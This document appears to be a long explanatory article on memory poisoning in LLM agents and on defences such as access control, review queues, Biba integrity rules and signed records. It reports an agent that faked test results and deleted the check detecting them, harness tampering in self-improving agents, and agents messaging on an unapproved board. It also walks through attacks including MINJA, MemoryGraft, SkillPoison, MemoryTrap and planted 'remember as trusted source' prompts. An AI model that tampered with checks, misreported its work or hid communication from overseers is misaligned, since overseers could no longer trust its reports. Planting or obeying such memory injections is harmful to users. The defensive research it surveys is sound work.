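Their measure, the behavioural corruption rate, is the share of cases in which the agent's final response matched the attacker's goal. It covers the whole attack, from memory write to final response, so it is closest to MPBench's overall figures. MPBench's attack success rate only measures whether the false content was stored, so it is closer to MINJA's injection rate. The figures still aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, memory systems and attacks differ.

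Without defences, the corruption rate with poisoned memory ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5 across ten models. With clean memory, the same models answered correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. GPT-5 scored highest with clean memory but also had the highest corruption rate, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer against memory poisoning.

Gao and colleagues found that checking entries before storage worked fairly well against first-level attacks but failed much more often against the other two levels. A stricter filter could reject the pieces of a second-level attack, but it would also reject true statements of the same kind.

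### Do legitimate memories dilute the attack?

The tests above mostly used small stores, whereas an agent that has worked in a hospital for a year has thousands of genuine records. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether MINJA still works when genuine records compete with the false ones. They tried 50 versions of the misleading note for one pair of patients and one question.

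| Conditions | GPT-4o-mini: attack success | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Empty store, 3 memories retrieved | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine memories in the store, 3 retrieved | about 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine memories in the store, 5 retrieved | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine memories in the store, 10 retrieved | 38% | 27% |

Attack success here means the agent used the wrong patient's data. In the last two rows, the attacker sent four misleading queries instead of two, but the extra queries had made little difference when the agent retrieved three memories.

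Six genuine memories, two of them about the victim, nearly stopped the attack because the agent retrieved them as examples in place of the false records. When the agent retrieved more examples, they again included the false records.

Dong and colleagues had also mixed genuine queries, usually 50, with the attacker's, but none of the genuine ones mentioned the victim. When they raised the number of genuine queries from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one health database, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on the other and from 98.9% to 97.8% for the shopping agent. They suggest that false records are harder to retrieve in the first database because its questions are short and similar across patients.

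So MINJA's average of 77% is a poor guide to a system with many records about the victim. But the health-record study is too narrow to show that such systems are safe. It used one pair of patients and small models, and it retrieved memories by counting the letters that would have to change to turn one query into another. Most of MINJA's tests instead used embeddings, which compare meaning.

Sunil and colleagues expect millions of records to make the attack very hard, but the difficulty probably depends on how many genuine records resemble the victim's query. A newly admitted patient would have few, and the user in the travel example may have no other memory about emergency bookings. Having many genuine records also helps less when an agent loads its whole memory into the prompt, as Hermes does, because the false entry then doesn't have to outrank other entries.

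Some attacks are fragile for other reasons. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), Zombie Agents, an earlier attack through web pages, needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would stop it. Memory systems that extract facts can also break an attack by rewording the planted text or separating a trigger from its instruction. Another paper called *MemPoison* (2026), unrelated to the benchmark, identifies both problems and presents an attack designed to avoid them, which joins the trigger and instruction in one statement so that the extractor keeps them together.

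An attack can also fail after the agent retrieves a false memory. In a Stanford student project, *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant memories that the agent would retrieve. The agent often saw the false value but still answered with the true one because a tool gave it authoritative data. That protection isn't available for a user's preferences or an unwritten company custom, where the memory may be the only source.

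Asking a model to judge each entry before storing it is less dependable. Sunil and colleagues tried this by having a model score each entry's trustworthiness from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with perfect scores, and 54 of them were malicious.

### Attacks on real products

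Researchers at the network company Cisco also found a way to poison the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and named the attack MemoryTrap. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler says the attack reached the agent's persistent memory and other instructions it trusts. He warns that one poisoned entry could spread to other sessions, users and subagents (agents that the main agent starts to do part of a task). Cisco disclosed the flaw, which has since been fixed. This is evidence that a widely used product was vulnerable, but not that anyone outside the research team exploited the flaw.

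The clearest real-world evidence comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. The companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy.

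Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently a mix-up with the number of prompts. The companies were all real businesses, including a security vendor. Free software for making the buttons was already available, and its promoters advertised it as a way to get a website into the memory of AI systems.

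A rule that takes facts only from user messages, like the one in AgentCore's built-in prompt, would not block this route, because the text arrives as the user's own message.

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't say how many changed a memory or a later recommendation. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The figures show that businesses want to influence assistants' memories and have cheap tools for trying.

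None of the companies were hackers or scammers, which is also consistent with the view that criminals don't yet use memory poisoning widely. But the absence of known criminal cases is weak evidence for that view. Microsoft recommends searching links to AI assistants for words such as "remember" and "trusted source". These searches would miss a false fact in a document, and a victim who gets bad advice a month later has little reason to connect it with a page the assistant once read.

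## What changes when an agent learns from its own records?

A sentence that a company plants in an assistant's memory remains one sentence, however often the assistant reads it. But some agents also record how each task went and use those records to do later tasks differently. In these agents, a false entry can lead to further entries that agree with it, so one bad write can do much more harm.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes a common form of this self-improving loop. The agent works through a stream of tasks and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each, with 1 for a pass. A separate step then updates the memory from the record of the run, sometimes without using the reward. The harness retrieves from that memory for later tasks. The model's parameters stay the same.

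### What self-improving agents store

The simplest systems keep successful runs and show them to the model as worked examples. *Bifrost* (2026) first adapts each old run to the new task's context, because a run from one domain may not fit another.

Other systems keep written lessons. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026), by Fang, Isahagian and colleagues at IBM Research, describes one that draws strategy tips from successful patterns, recovery tips from how runs handled failures, and optimisation tips from runs that succeeded inefficiently. The system also records where its tips came from.

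An agent can also save skills, which are reusable procedures or code. *S3Gym* (2026), a paper on whether models can improve by testing and judging themselves, describes two examples. Voyager adds skills to a library, and the newer MetaSkill-Evolve rewrites both its skill files and the procedure for improving them.

An agent's traces can become training data, which changes the model itself. *S3Gym*'s examples include STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning, and RetroAgent, which trains an agent with feedback from reviewing its own episodes. Once a false record has affected the model's parameters, deleting the record does not remove its influence.

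Finally, some agents edit their own harness. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of modified versions. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50% without any change to the underlying model. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes later systems of this kind, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works.

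### How a false lesson gains support

Suppose the shop's support agent has stored the lesson that repeat customers' orders don't need an address check. It then skips the check on those orders. Most parcels still arrive because most addresses are correct, and the harness records each delivery as a success. When the agent later looks for patterns in its successful runs, it finds several without an address check and stores the lesson again. The successes are real, but they aren't evidence that skipping the check is safe.

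*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. The step that writes new lessons can repeat an old lesson's error without having that lesson as input, because the runs it draws on already reflect it. Deleting the old lesson therefore doesn't correct those runs or remove the later lessons drawn from them.

Two features of current systems make this more likely. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to follow retrieved examples closely, so an error in one stored run carries over to similar tasks. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), self-improving memory systems typically store each lesson as a definite statement, without noting how uncertain it is.

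In this example with invented numbers, the shop's agent has 20 lessons, one of them false. The agent retrieves the false lesson, or a later entry supporting it, in one task in five. Each time, the agent follows the lesson, the run counts as a success, and the agent writes one more supporting entry. Other tasks add no entries, and nobody deletes any.

| Tasks completed | Entries supporting the false lesson | All entries | False share |
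|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| 25 | 6 | 25 | 24% |
| 50 | 11 | 30 | 37% |
| 100 | 21 | 40 | 53% |

After 100 tasks, the false lesson appears to be supported by 21 separate observations, but 20 of them exist only because the agent followed the first.

The growth depends heavily on the assumptions. If every task adds an entry supporting whichever lesson it used, the true lessons gain support too, and the false share after 100 tasks is 21 in 120, or 17.5%. If the agent also picks one lesson at random for each task, the false share stays at 5% on average. A false lesson's share therefore grows if the agent retrieves it disproportionately often for its share of the store, or if following it adds more entries than following a true one.

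Evidence that this happens in real agents is still limited. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons, which is consistent with agents reproducing their errors but doesn't prove that the earlier lessons caused the later ones. They don't claim that errors always grow.

Their comparison of memory designs gives some indirect support. They tested three models on each of three benchmarks. Agents that stored only records of runs did better than agents that stored only inferred lessons in seven of the nine combinations, and about equally well in the other two. The researchers' design, which stores the runs, works out guidance for each task and then discards it, had the highest success rate in seven of the nine. An error can still persist in this design, because the agent may draw the same faulty lesson from the same stored run.

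An agent that learns from experience can perform worse than one with no memory. With Llama 4 Scout, ExpeL, a method that collects lessons across runs, completed 7.2% of the simulated household tasks in one benchmark, compared with 29.3% for a basic agent. ExpeL did much better than the basic agent with the other two models, so the harm isn't general. *Hippo* (2026) reports a similar decline in agents that keep accumulating experience without consolidating it. Their early gains fade, and their performance can eventually fall below that of an agent without memory.

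### MemoryGraft and successes that never happened

An attacker can start such a loop by planting a record of a success that never happened, as Srivastava and He demonstrated in *MemoryGraft* in December 2025. They targeted DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the MetaGPT software framework, running on GPT-4o. According to the paper, DataInterpreter reuses saved solutions as examples, as MINJA's targets did, but saves only those from tasks it judges successful.

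The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker places a documentation file, such as a README in a code repository, where the agent will read it. The file looks like ordinary guidance and contains a block of Python code.
2. The agent runs the code.
3. The code creates a memory store of 110 "experiences" in a shared location that later sessions use. Of these, 100 describe sound practice and 10 describe unsafe shortcuts, which the attacker has labelled "validated" and "safe".
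4. A user later asks for similar work, and the harness retrieves some of the shortcuts as examples of what succeeded before.

In one planted entry, the recommended way to check a data file's structure quickly is to skip the strict checks and mark validation as passed. Other entries involve running a script from a remote address or uploading the dataset to an outside server.

Unlike AgentPoison, MemoryGraft needs no trigger phrase, because the planted entries describe work that users request anyway. The harness searches the store twice, once by shared words and once by embedding, and takes up to three entries from each search, so a planted entry only has to rank highly in one of them.

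Srivastava and He tested 12 requests. The harness retrieved 48 entries, and 23 (47.9%) were planted, although planted entries made up only 9% of the store. In the illustration above, this over-retrieval lets a false lesson gain influence.

However, the experiment measured only retrieval. The paper claims that the agent then adopts the unsafe shortcuts, but it reports no count of harmful actions. The *MemPoison* benchmark has a separate category for cases in which a retrieved entry didn't cause the response. *MemoryDojo* (2026), another benchmark, measures the outcomes missing from the experiment in two ways: the share of runs in which the attacker achieves the goal in at least one later session, and the share of all later tasks in which that happens.

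The test requests also favoured the attack. Several ask for the shortcut outright, such as skipping validation "but keep pipeline green" or uploading data without approvals, though Srivastava and He describe them as common tasks. A neutral request to remove duplicate rows might have retrieved far fewer planted entries. The attacker's file also supplied the 100 sound entries, so the experiment doesn't show how the planted ones would compete with an agent's own experience.

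The attack also assumes that the agent runs code it finds in documentation. An attacker who can get an agent to run Python may be able to steal or delete data immediately, without involving its memory. Using the memory lets the attack persist and, if several users share the store, reach more of them.

Srivastava and He suggest that the agent sign the experiences it has validated. But *MemLineage* (2026) considers a version of the attack in which the agent itself saves the planted entry, so the entry has a valid signature.

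### Real successes that teach the wrong lesson

Planted misbehaviour often fails to become a lasting skill. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier attacks against two systems that extract skills from an agent's runs. In 36 attempts, the systems rejected the planted material 24 times, kept part of the harmful behaviour 9 times and kept all of it 3 times. Some attempts failed because the harmful step visibly conflicted with the task, and others because a few successes weren't enough to support a general skill.

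The attack that Zhang, He and colleagues propose uses only real successes. The attacker selects runs from several kinds of task where some behaviour was appropriate, and attaches notes that credit the behaviour for the success. The extractor then writes a skill that recommends the behaviour but omits the conditions that made it appropriate. At the shop, an attacker might select cases in which the agent rightly refunded cheap items without asking for a photo of the damage. The resulting skill could be never to ask for photos, even when the item is an expensive camera.

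The reported attack success rate is 95.7%, even though every run had completed its task correctly and passed verification. But the attacker needs considerable access, including the ability to choose which runs the extractor receives and add notes to them.

The order in which an agent processes its experiences can also affect its behaviour. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how memories form, includes a test that changes only this order. In random order, DeepSeek kept to the reference behaviour in 77.5% of cases and Claude in 83.5%. In an order designed to mislead, the rates fell to 42.1% and 62.4%. Checking each experience separately wouldn't reveal this attack, because none of them has changed.

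### A test run that never happened

An agent can also produce false evidence with no attacker involved. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example that Zhang, Hu and colleagues reproduce, the text shows a command to run a software project's tests, followed by six passes in 0.001 seconds. Although the model had not run any tests, it then explained what each one had checked and concluded that its fix was verified.

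The paper treats this as a hallucination: the model made up the output. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the work, reports in its own account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that the false log became part of the agent's context and the agent later treated it as proof that its code changes had passed all the tests. The benchmark had its own tests, so an invented pass couldn't raise the agent's score directly, but it did give the agent less reason to keep looking for the fault.

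The researchers then asked the system to reduce these inventions. Whenever a tool really ran, the harness put markers around the record. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers used this check to score each new agent on three tasks, with a maximum score of 2.

Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 through genuine changes. Its line of development included attempts to remove invented tool results from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the check could no longer detect them.

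The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when they left it visible. They discovered the deletion because the system kept a history of every code change, and the agents couldn't modify the part that maintained the archive. Wang, Zhang and Shao (*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, 2026) found apparent tampering in all five systems they examined, in an estimated 18% to 85% of rounds depending on the system. Some early cases persisted into the final agents.

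### Evidence from outside the agent

A record of success is useful evidence only if a failed run would have produced a different record. The six invented passes don't meet this standard, because the model could have written them whether or not the fix worked. The word "validated" in MemoryGraft's planted entries doesn't meet it either, because the attacker wrote it without validating anything. Some systems rely by design on the agent's own judgment of whether a run succeeded. ReasoningBank, another system in *S3Gym*'s overview, draws general strategies from runs that the agent has judged to be successes or failures.

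An agent in a self-improving loop should therefore not be the only author of the evidence that it has improved. For a coding agent, the program that runs the tests could record the results where the agent can't edit them. The agent could still write its own lessons, but the system would count a lesson as supported only if it pointed to one of those results. The code that produces the evidence also has to have the same protection, since the agent with the perfect score changed the logging code and left the scoring code alone.

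In the illustration with 20 lessons, suppose an outside test rejects nine in ten runs that follow the false lesson, and the agent writes supporting entries only for runs that pass. It then adds 2 false entries in 100 tasks instead of 20, and the false share ends at 3 in 22, or about 14%, instead of 53%.

The requirement isn't sufficient. The runs in the *SkillPoison* attack had passed real checks, and the attacker did harm by controlling which runs the extractor saw and how the notes explained them. An independent result also has to be available. Software often comes with tests, but the shop can't quickly test whether skipping an address check was wise, and it may only find out when a parcel goes to the wrong house.

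## Who should be allowed to write, and where?

If a coding agent writes both its lessons and the test results that support them, it can back up a mistaken lesson with false results. Having someone or something else write the results is a form of access control, which means deciding which users and programs may perform which operations on which stores. The operating system or storage service enforces these rules, so they hold even when the model ignores an instruction.

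Written instructions often have no such enforcement. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that coding agents load into their prompts, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. Microsoft's developer guidance page *Manage agentic memory safety* recommends separating users' memories with access lists and limited credentials, and warns against relying on prompts to do it.

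### An access matrix for a coding agent

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that fixes bugs in several projects and keeps lessons from earlier runs. The table illustrates one possible policy, which is untested. "Create" means adding a new record, and "append" means adding to a record without changing its existing content. "Promote" means moving a proposed lesson from a holding area into the store that later sessions load.

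| Principal | Project files | Audit log | Test results | Proposed lessons (holding area) | Approved lessons | Rules and settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | create, append, alter, delete, read | read | read | create | read | read, except the scoring tests |
| Programs the agent runs | create, append, alter, delete, read | none | none | none | none | none |
| Harness | read | create, append | read | create | read | read |
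| Test runner | read | none | create, append | none | none | read |
| User | create, append, alter, delete, read | read | read | create, read | read | read |
| Reviewer | read | read | read | read, delete, promote | read, delete | read |
| Operator | read | read, delete after expiry | read | read, delete | read, delete | create, append, alter, delete, read |

The agent has full control of the project files because editing them is its job. It can propose a lesson but can't read the holding area, because reading an unapproved lesson could influence it. It also can't alter approved lessons, because a single injected instruction could then rewrite advice a reviewer had already checked. To correct an approved lesson, someone proposes a new one and the reviewer deletes the old one.

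Programs that the agent runs should be able to write only to the project files, because strangers wrote many of those programs. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post on the website of the security community OWASP, describes Cisco's MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code. A developer copied a code repository, the agent noticed missing packages and offered to install them, and the developer agreed. Malicious code then reached the agent's memory, its system prompt and its global hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs automatically. One approval could therefore affect later sessions in other projects. Anthropic's fix removed user memories from the system prompt, which gives a planted memory less authority but doesn't by itself stop an installed package from writing one.

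The test runner is a separate principal so that the agent can't write its own scores. It should run the agent's code in an isolated process and record the result from outside that process. The tests used for scoring should be stored with the rules and settings, where only the operator can change them.

Nobody may alter the audit log, and the operator may delete entries only after a set period. This rule depends on the operator being honest, since Shah and Kathrotia's design assumes that the operator doesn't rewrite the log.

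A matrix like this fails if two of its columns share a location. If the lessons are files in the project directory, anyone who can edit the project can also edit the lessons. Restricting which tools the agent can use may not help, because a file-writing tool that accepts any path can reach every column. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks that all restricted which tools an agent could use, but none checked the arguments of each call by default. The company would need to keep the lessons under a different account or in a separate service.

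### What the controls cost

If an agent can't alter its log, it can't remove the evidence when it makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instruction. But a password logged by accident also stays there until the operator removes it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping mostly identifiers and hashes in the log, and the full text in a store that is encrypted or open to few people. An agent that learns from past runs still has to read some of that full text, which may include text written by a stranger.

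Records should come from the harness rather than the model, because the model may misreport what it read or did. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent, for example, made up a test run. Code in the harness can record the actual event, and this adds little overhead. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, recording a memory write took a median of 15 microseconds and about 500 bytes. But the harness can only record what passes through it, so an attacker could steer the agent onto a channel that the harness doesn't log. An attacker could also flood the log with events. Shah and Kathrotia leave both problems open.

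If an agent can write its own lessons but not its scores, it can't raise a score by editing the record. It also can't repair a faulty test. Until someone else does, correct fixes may keep failing, and the agent may learn to avoid them.

Each user or project can have its own namespace, which is a labelled partition of a store. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* gives the pattern "/support-agent/{actorId}/preferences", in which the system fills in the user's identifier at the time of the call. An access policy limits which namespaces the agent's role can reach, so the storage service rejects requests for any others, including when the agent has built the name incorrectly.

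If one role serves every customer, it needs access to all their namespaces, so the policy also allows requests for the wrong customer's namespace. Only the code that fills in the identifier then keeps customers apart, unless each session receives narrower credentials.

Namespaces limit how far a false entry can spread, but they also limit the spread of useful lessons. An agent that learns how to fix a build problem in one project has to learn it again in the next. AWS accepts shared namespaces for purposes such as common product knowledge, provided someone designs them deliberately and lists the agents that may use them.

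### The holding area and promotion

The holding area separates proposing a lesson from relying on it. For the coding agent, promotion could work like this:

1. The agent proposes a lesson and names the runs that support it.
2. The harness stores the proposal with its own record of those runs, including the web pages and files the agent read.
3. A program checks that the test results exist, that the tests passed, and that the test runner wrote them.
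4. A reviewer sees the exact text and its sources, then promotes or deletes it.
5. The harness logs the decision. Proposals that nobody reviews expire.

Shah and Kathrotia want an entry's source checked as well as its test results before it is promoted, because code can pass its tests and still contain a vulnerability.

If the company's agents proposed 60 lessons a day and each took two minutes to check, human review would take two hours a day. A tired reviewer may approve everything, and even a careful one may miss a plausible falsehood. VerificAgent, a system that Lin and colleagues describe, limits the work by having people audit candidate memories and then freezing the approved set, so the agent stops learning until the next audit.

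A user's "yes" in the conversation is poor evidence that the user approved a particular entry. One of the MPBench attacks planted a security exemption to be saved when the user said "yes". The harness should show the exact entry in a separate dialog box that the model can't write to or answer.

Replacing the reviewer with a model saves time, but the models that Sunil and colleagues tried as judges were unreliable.

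### Biba's integrity rule

Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem long before language models. Kenneth Biba's integrity model, published in 1977, gives every subject (an active party, such as a user or program) and every object (such as a file) an integrity level. Its strict form has two rules:

- A subject may write to an object only if the subject's level is at least as high as the object's. A program of low integrity therefore can't corrupt a trusted file.
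- A subject may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's. A trusted program therefore can't act on untrusted data.

An agent that reads the web and keeps its own memory can't follow both rules and have a trustworthy memory. Let W, A and M be the integrity levels of a web page, the agent and its memory. Reading the page requires W ≥ A, writing the memory requires A ≥ M, and reading it later requires M ≥ A. The last two conditions make M equal to A, so the memory can have no more integrity than the least trusted page the agent may read. The same limit applies to any code the agent writes.

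The company could accept this and treat everything the agent produces as untrusted, or it could stop the agent from reading the web, though many tasks require it. Biba also described a more flexible policy, in which a subject may read low-integrity data but its own integrity level then drops to match. Under that policy, the agent could write to trusted memory only until it opened its first web page, which would happen within minutes on most research tasks.

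The holding area is another solution, but it is an exception to Biba's rules. A reviewer reads untrusted proposals and then writes to a trusted store, which the strict form of the rules forbids. Raising the trust level of content in this way is called endorsement, and the design is only as sound as the reviewer's judgment. Its advantage is that untrusted content enters trusted memory at one known point, where the company can concentrate its checks.

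### What AWS, Microsoft and OWASP recommend

AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* describes five levels of maturity. At the lowest, all agents, users and sessions share one memory. The second level partitions memory by user or session, and the third adds automatic namespaces and content scanning. Tool results and messages from other agents don't go through the same checks as everything else until the fourth level. A team could therefore reach the third level while web content still entered memory unchecked.

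AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* is stricter on this point. It names four write paths (user input, tool results, messages between agents, and consolidation) and warns that checking only the public interface leaves the other three open. AWS recommends three kinds of check:

- the format, including the length of each field
- the content, using its Guardrails product to look for injections and forbidden topics
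- whether the entry fits the current task.

The content check runs before the system stores an event and again before consolidation. The system blocks clear attacks and holds ambiguous entries for human review, with a record of each entry's agent, session, time and source. AWS also advises limiting which roles may create events. It makes the developer, not Amazon, responsible for validating input and preventing injection during memory extraction.

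AWS recommends storing an HMAC with each sensitive record and checking it before the agent uses the record. This detects changes made outside the normal write process, but not a false entry that the agent saved through that process. When an agent reads a memory, Microsoft recommends treating its content as a candidate for the prompt, not as established truth. Microsoft also recommends checking that the memory is relevant and recent, scanning it again, and not letting it override safety controls.

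AWS also recommends that developers set alarms for attempts to read other namespaces and for unusually frequent writes by one agent. The second alarm might detect an attacker who repeats a claim many times, but it wouldn't detect a single false fact on a web page.

All of these are recommendations, and neither company reports how much any of them reduces attacks. Microsoft does list drawbacks, including more complex systems, large logs and slower retrieval. Separate namespaces should block MINJA's main route, though this is an inference from how the attack works. There is more direct evidence on content scanning. Even the best scanner in Dash and colleagues' tests missed most ordinary-looking attacks.

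There is little research on the other controls. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers up to March 2026. None of the 12 defences it compared covered memory integrity, and all ten benchmarks tested only a single session, though the exact counts depend on one analyst's classification. The paper recommends that systems quarantine any entry whose origin they can't establish, which is another use for a holding area. MPBench does test a second session, but the defences it measured were scanners.

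OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December, with input from over 100 researchers, companies and other contributors. Entry ASI06, "Memory & Context Poisoning", covers attacker-controlled content that an agent keeps and continues to trust. The entry's co-lead argues in the post on MemoryTrap that stored context, hooks and configuration files need the same scrutiny as credentials and code execution. The post supports this with one vulnerability and does not measure how well any defence works.

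OWASP also has a free tool, Agent Memory Guard, designed around ASI06. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the tool combines detectors with access policies, labels for classes of source, and snapshots that allow a rollback. Its benchmark consists of 40 hand-picked attack texts. These are enough to find obvious failures but too few to predict how the tool would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

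### Verifiable Memory Governance

In their April 2026 survey, Lin and colleagues formally define their five requirements for governing memory. They call the requirements primitives and the whole set Verifiable Memory Governance. In the table, Mₜ is the store at time t, m is an entry in it, src(m) is the entry's source, and scope(m) is the set of principals allowed to see it.

| Primitive | Requirement | Formal condition |
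|---|---|---|
| Write Authorization | Every entry has an authenticated source and passed an explicit check | For every m in Mₜ, src(m) exists and auth(src(m), m, t) = 1 |
| Provenance Visibility | An investigator can trace every entry to its original write, through any summaries or merges | For every m in Mₜ, Queryable(m) and LineageComplete(m) |
| Principal-Scoped Retrieval | A query returns only entries that the requester may see | For every query q and principal p, R(q, p, Mₜ) ⊆ {m : p ∈ scope(m)} |
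| Rollbackability | The operator can restore the exact store from an earlier time | For t₀ < t, rollback(Mₜ, t₀) = Mₜ₀ |
| Verified Forgetting | Queries designed to recover deleted content rarely succeed | Pr[Expose(q, F(Mₜ)) = 1] ≤ ε |

In the last row, F deletes the content, Expose equals 1 if a query q recovers enough of it, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of that happening.

Among the primitives, forgetting depends on rollback, rollback on provenance, and provenance on write authorization, because a history that starts with an unknown writer can't show who was responsible. Scoped retrieval is separate from these four, but no system can promise confidentiality without it. Lin and colleagues found that provenance is still rare in published designs and recommend building it before the primitives that depend on it.

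The requirements for rollback and deletion can also conflict. Rollback needs snapshots of earlier states, but a snapshot may contain text that a user later asked the system to forget. To meet both requirements, a system would have to remove that text from its snapshots too, and then it could no longer restore the exact earlier state.

The framework is a proposal. Lin and colleagues suggest a metric for each primitive but don't report testing a system against all five.

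### When an authorised writer stores an outsider's text

Web page authors have no row in the access matrix, so they have no permission to write anything. The attacks in MPBench still put these authors' text into memory by influencing what the agent writes, since the agent does have permission. Security engineers call the agent in this case a confused deputy, a program that has been led to use its authority for someone who lacks it.

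Suppose a README file contains a false claim that a project's tests work only with certificate checks turned off. The coding agent reads it, turns the checks off, passes the tests and proposes turning them off as a lesson. The matrix allows every one of these operations. The agent may read project files and create proposals, and the test runner recorded a real pass.

Write Authorization has the same problem, because its condition depends on what counts as an entry's source. If src(m) is the harness, every entry passes, including the false lesson. If src(m) is the person who wrote the README, the system probably can't authenticate them and would have to reject almost everything the agent learns from outside text.

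Microsoft recommends confirming that the user intended a memory write and avoiding automatic writes based on untrusted sources. That would stop some attacks, but perhaps not those that use "Summarize with AI" buttons, whose text looks like the user's own request.

Access rules still restrict where the text can go. In this design, the false lesson goes into one project's holding area, beside a record showing that the agent had read the README. Without the rules, the lesson could have gone straight into every project's memory, and the agent could have deleted the record of where it came from.

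### Stores that several agents share

If one agent can write to a store and another can read it, the first can send messages to the second, whatever the store's purpose. Ten agents that can all read and write one store have 90 one-way channels between them. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had approved.

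False content can spread through such channels without further effort by the attacker. Lin and colleagues cite research in which a single adversarial input spread to about a million agents through pairwise exchanges. Giving each shared store a single writer can reduce the risk. This arrangement suits common product knowledge, which many agents read and few need to change. Agents that work together on a task need to exchange intermediate results, so AWS suggests giving them a namespace limited to the team.

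Permissions may also have to change as agents join or leave a task. Collaborative Memory, another system in Lin and colleagues' survey, uses a graph that changes over time to represent which principals can access which resources. Removing an agent from the graph ends its access, but the notes it has already written may remain in other agents' memories.

OWASP's *Input threats* recommends monitoring for communication between agents that don't normally interact, and isolating suspected agents until someone has reviewed the case. The monitoring only covers channels that someone has identified, though. For example, two coding agents that can edit the same project can leave each other messages in the comments of a source file, which a monitor may not cover.

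## What does signing a record prove?

Access rules protect a store only if every write passes through the code that enforces them. An attacker who finds a misconfigured database can bypass the harness and insert an entry. Signing addresses this case by having the harness attach a tag to every entry it saves and later ignore any entry without a valid tag. The technique is well established in other areas of computing, but Chen and colleagues found that research on agent security had made little use of it.

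### From write to read

Suppose the shop's harness saves the entry "A manager approved a refund for order XYZ-123." Signing it at write time takes four steps:

1. The harness puts the text into a record, along with facts such as who wrote it and when.
2. It converts the record into a sequence of bytes.
3. A signing service, which holds the key, computes a tag from those bytes.
4. The store saves the record and the tag together.

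When the harness retrieves the record a week later, it rebuilds the bytes and checks the tag. If the check fails, it drops the entry and logs the failure. Otherwise, it puts the text it just checked into the prompt.

That last step is easy to get wrong. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested a prototype that built the prompt from the string it had submitted for checking instead of the content stored in the approved record. Leong notes that the tests therefore don't establish that only authenticated bytes reach the model.

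The check also has to run outside the model, because the text of a memory doesn't show whether its claim of authority is genuine. In one of Leong's experiments, an agent's memory held an instruction to preserve some files and a forged notice ordering their deletion. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool in every trial. The forged notice claimed high authority, but all ten models in a related test also followed a casual request that claimed none.

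Designs differ in whether they check tags before or after searching the store. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) describes a defence that discards invalid entries and then searches the rest. *MemLineage* describes a system that searches first and then checks the results. Forged entries can't reach the prompt in either design, but in the second they could still displace genuine entries from the search results.

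### One key for everyone, or one for each writer

SMSR tags every entry with an HMAC under a single server key. MemLineage gives each principal its own key pair for Ed25519, a widely used digital signature scheme.

| | HMAC with one shared key | Ed25519 with a key pair for each principal |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make a valid tag | Anyone with the key, including every service that checks tags | The holder of that principal's private key |
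| Who can check a tag | Anyone with the key | Anyone with the public key |
| What a valid tag identifies | The group of key holders | One principal |
| What a thief can do with a stolen key | Write as anyone | Write as that principal |
| What the system must keep to check old entries | The old secret key, which can still make new tags | The old public key, which can't make any |

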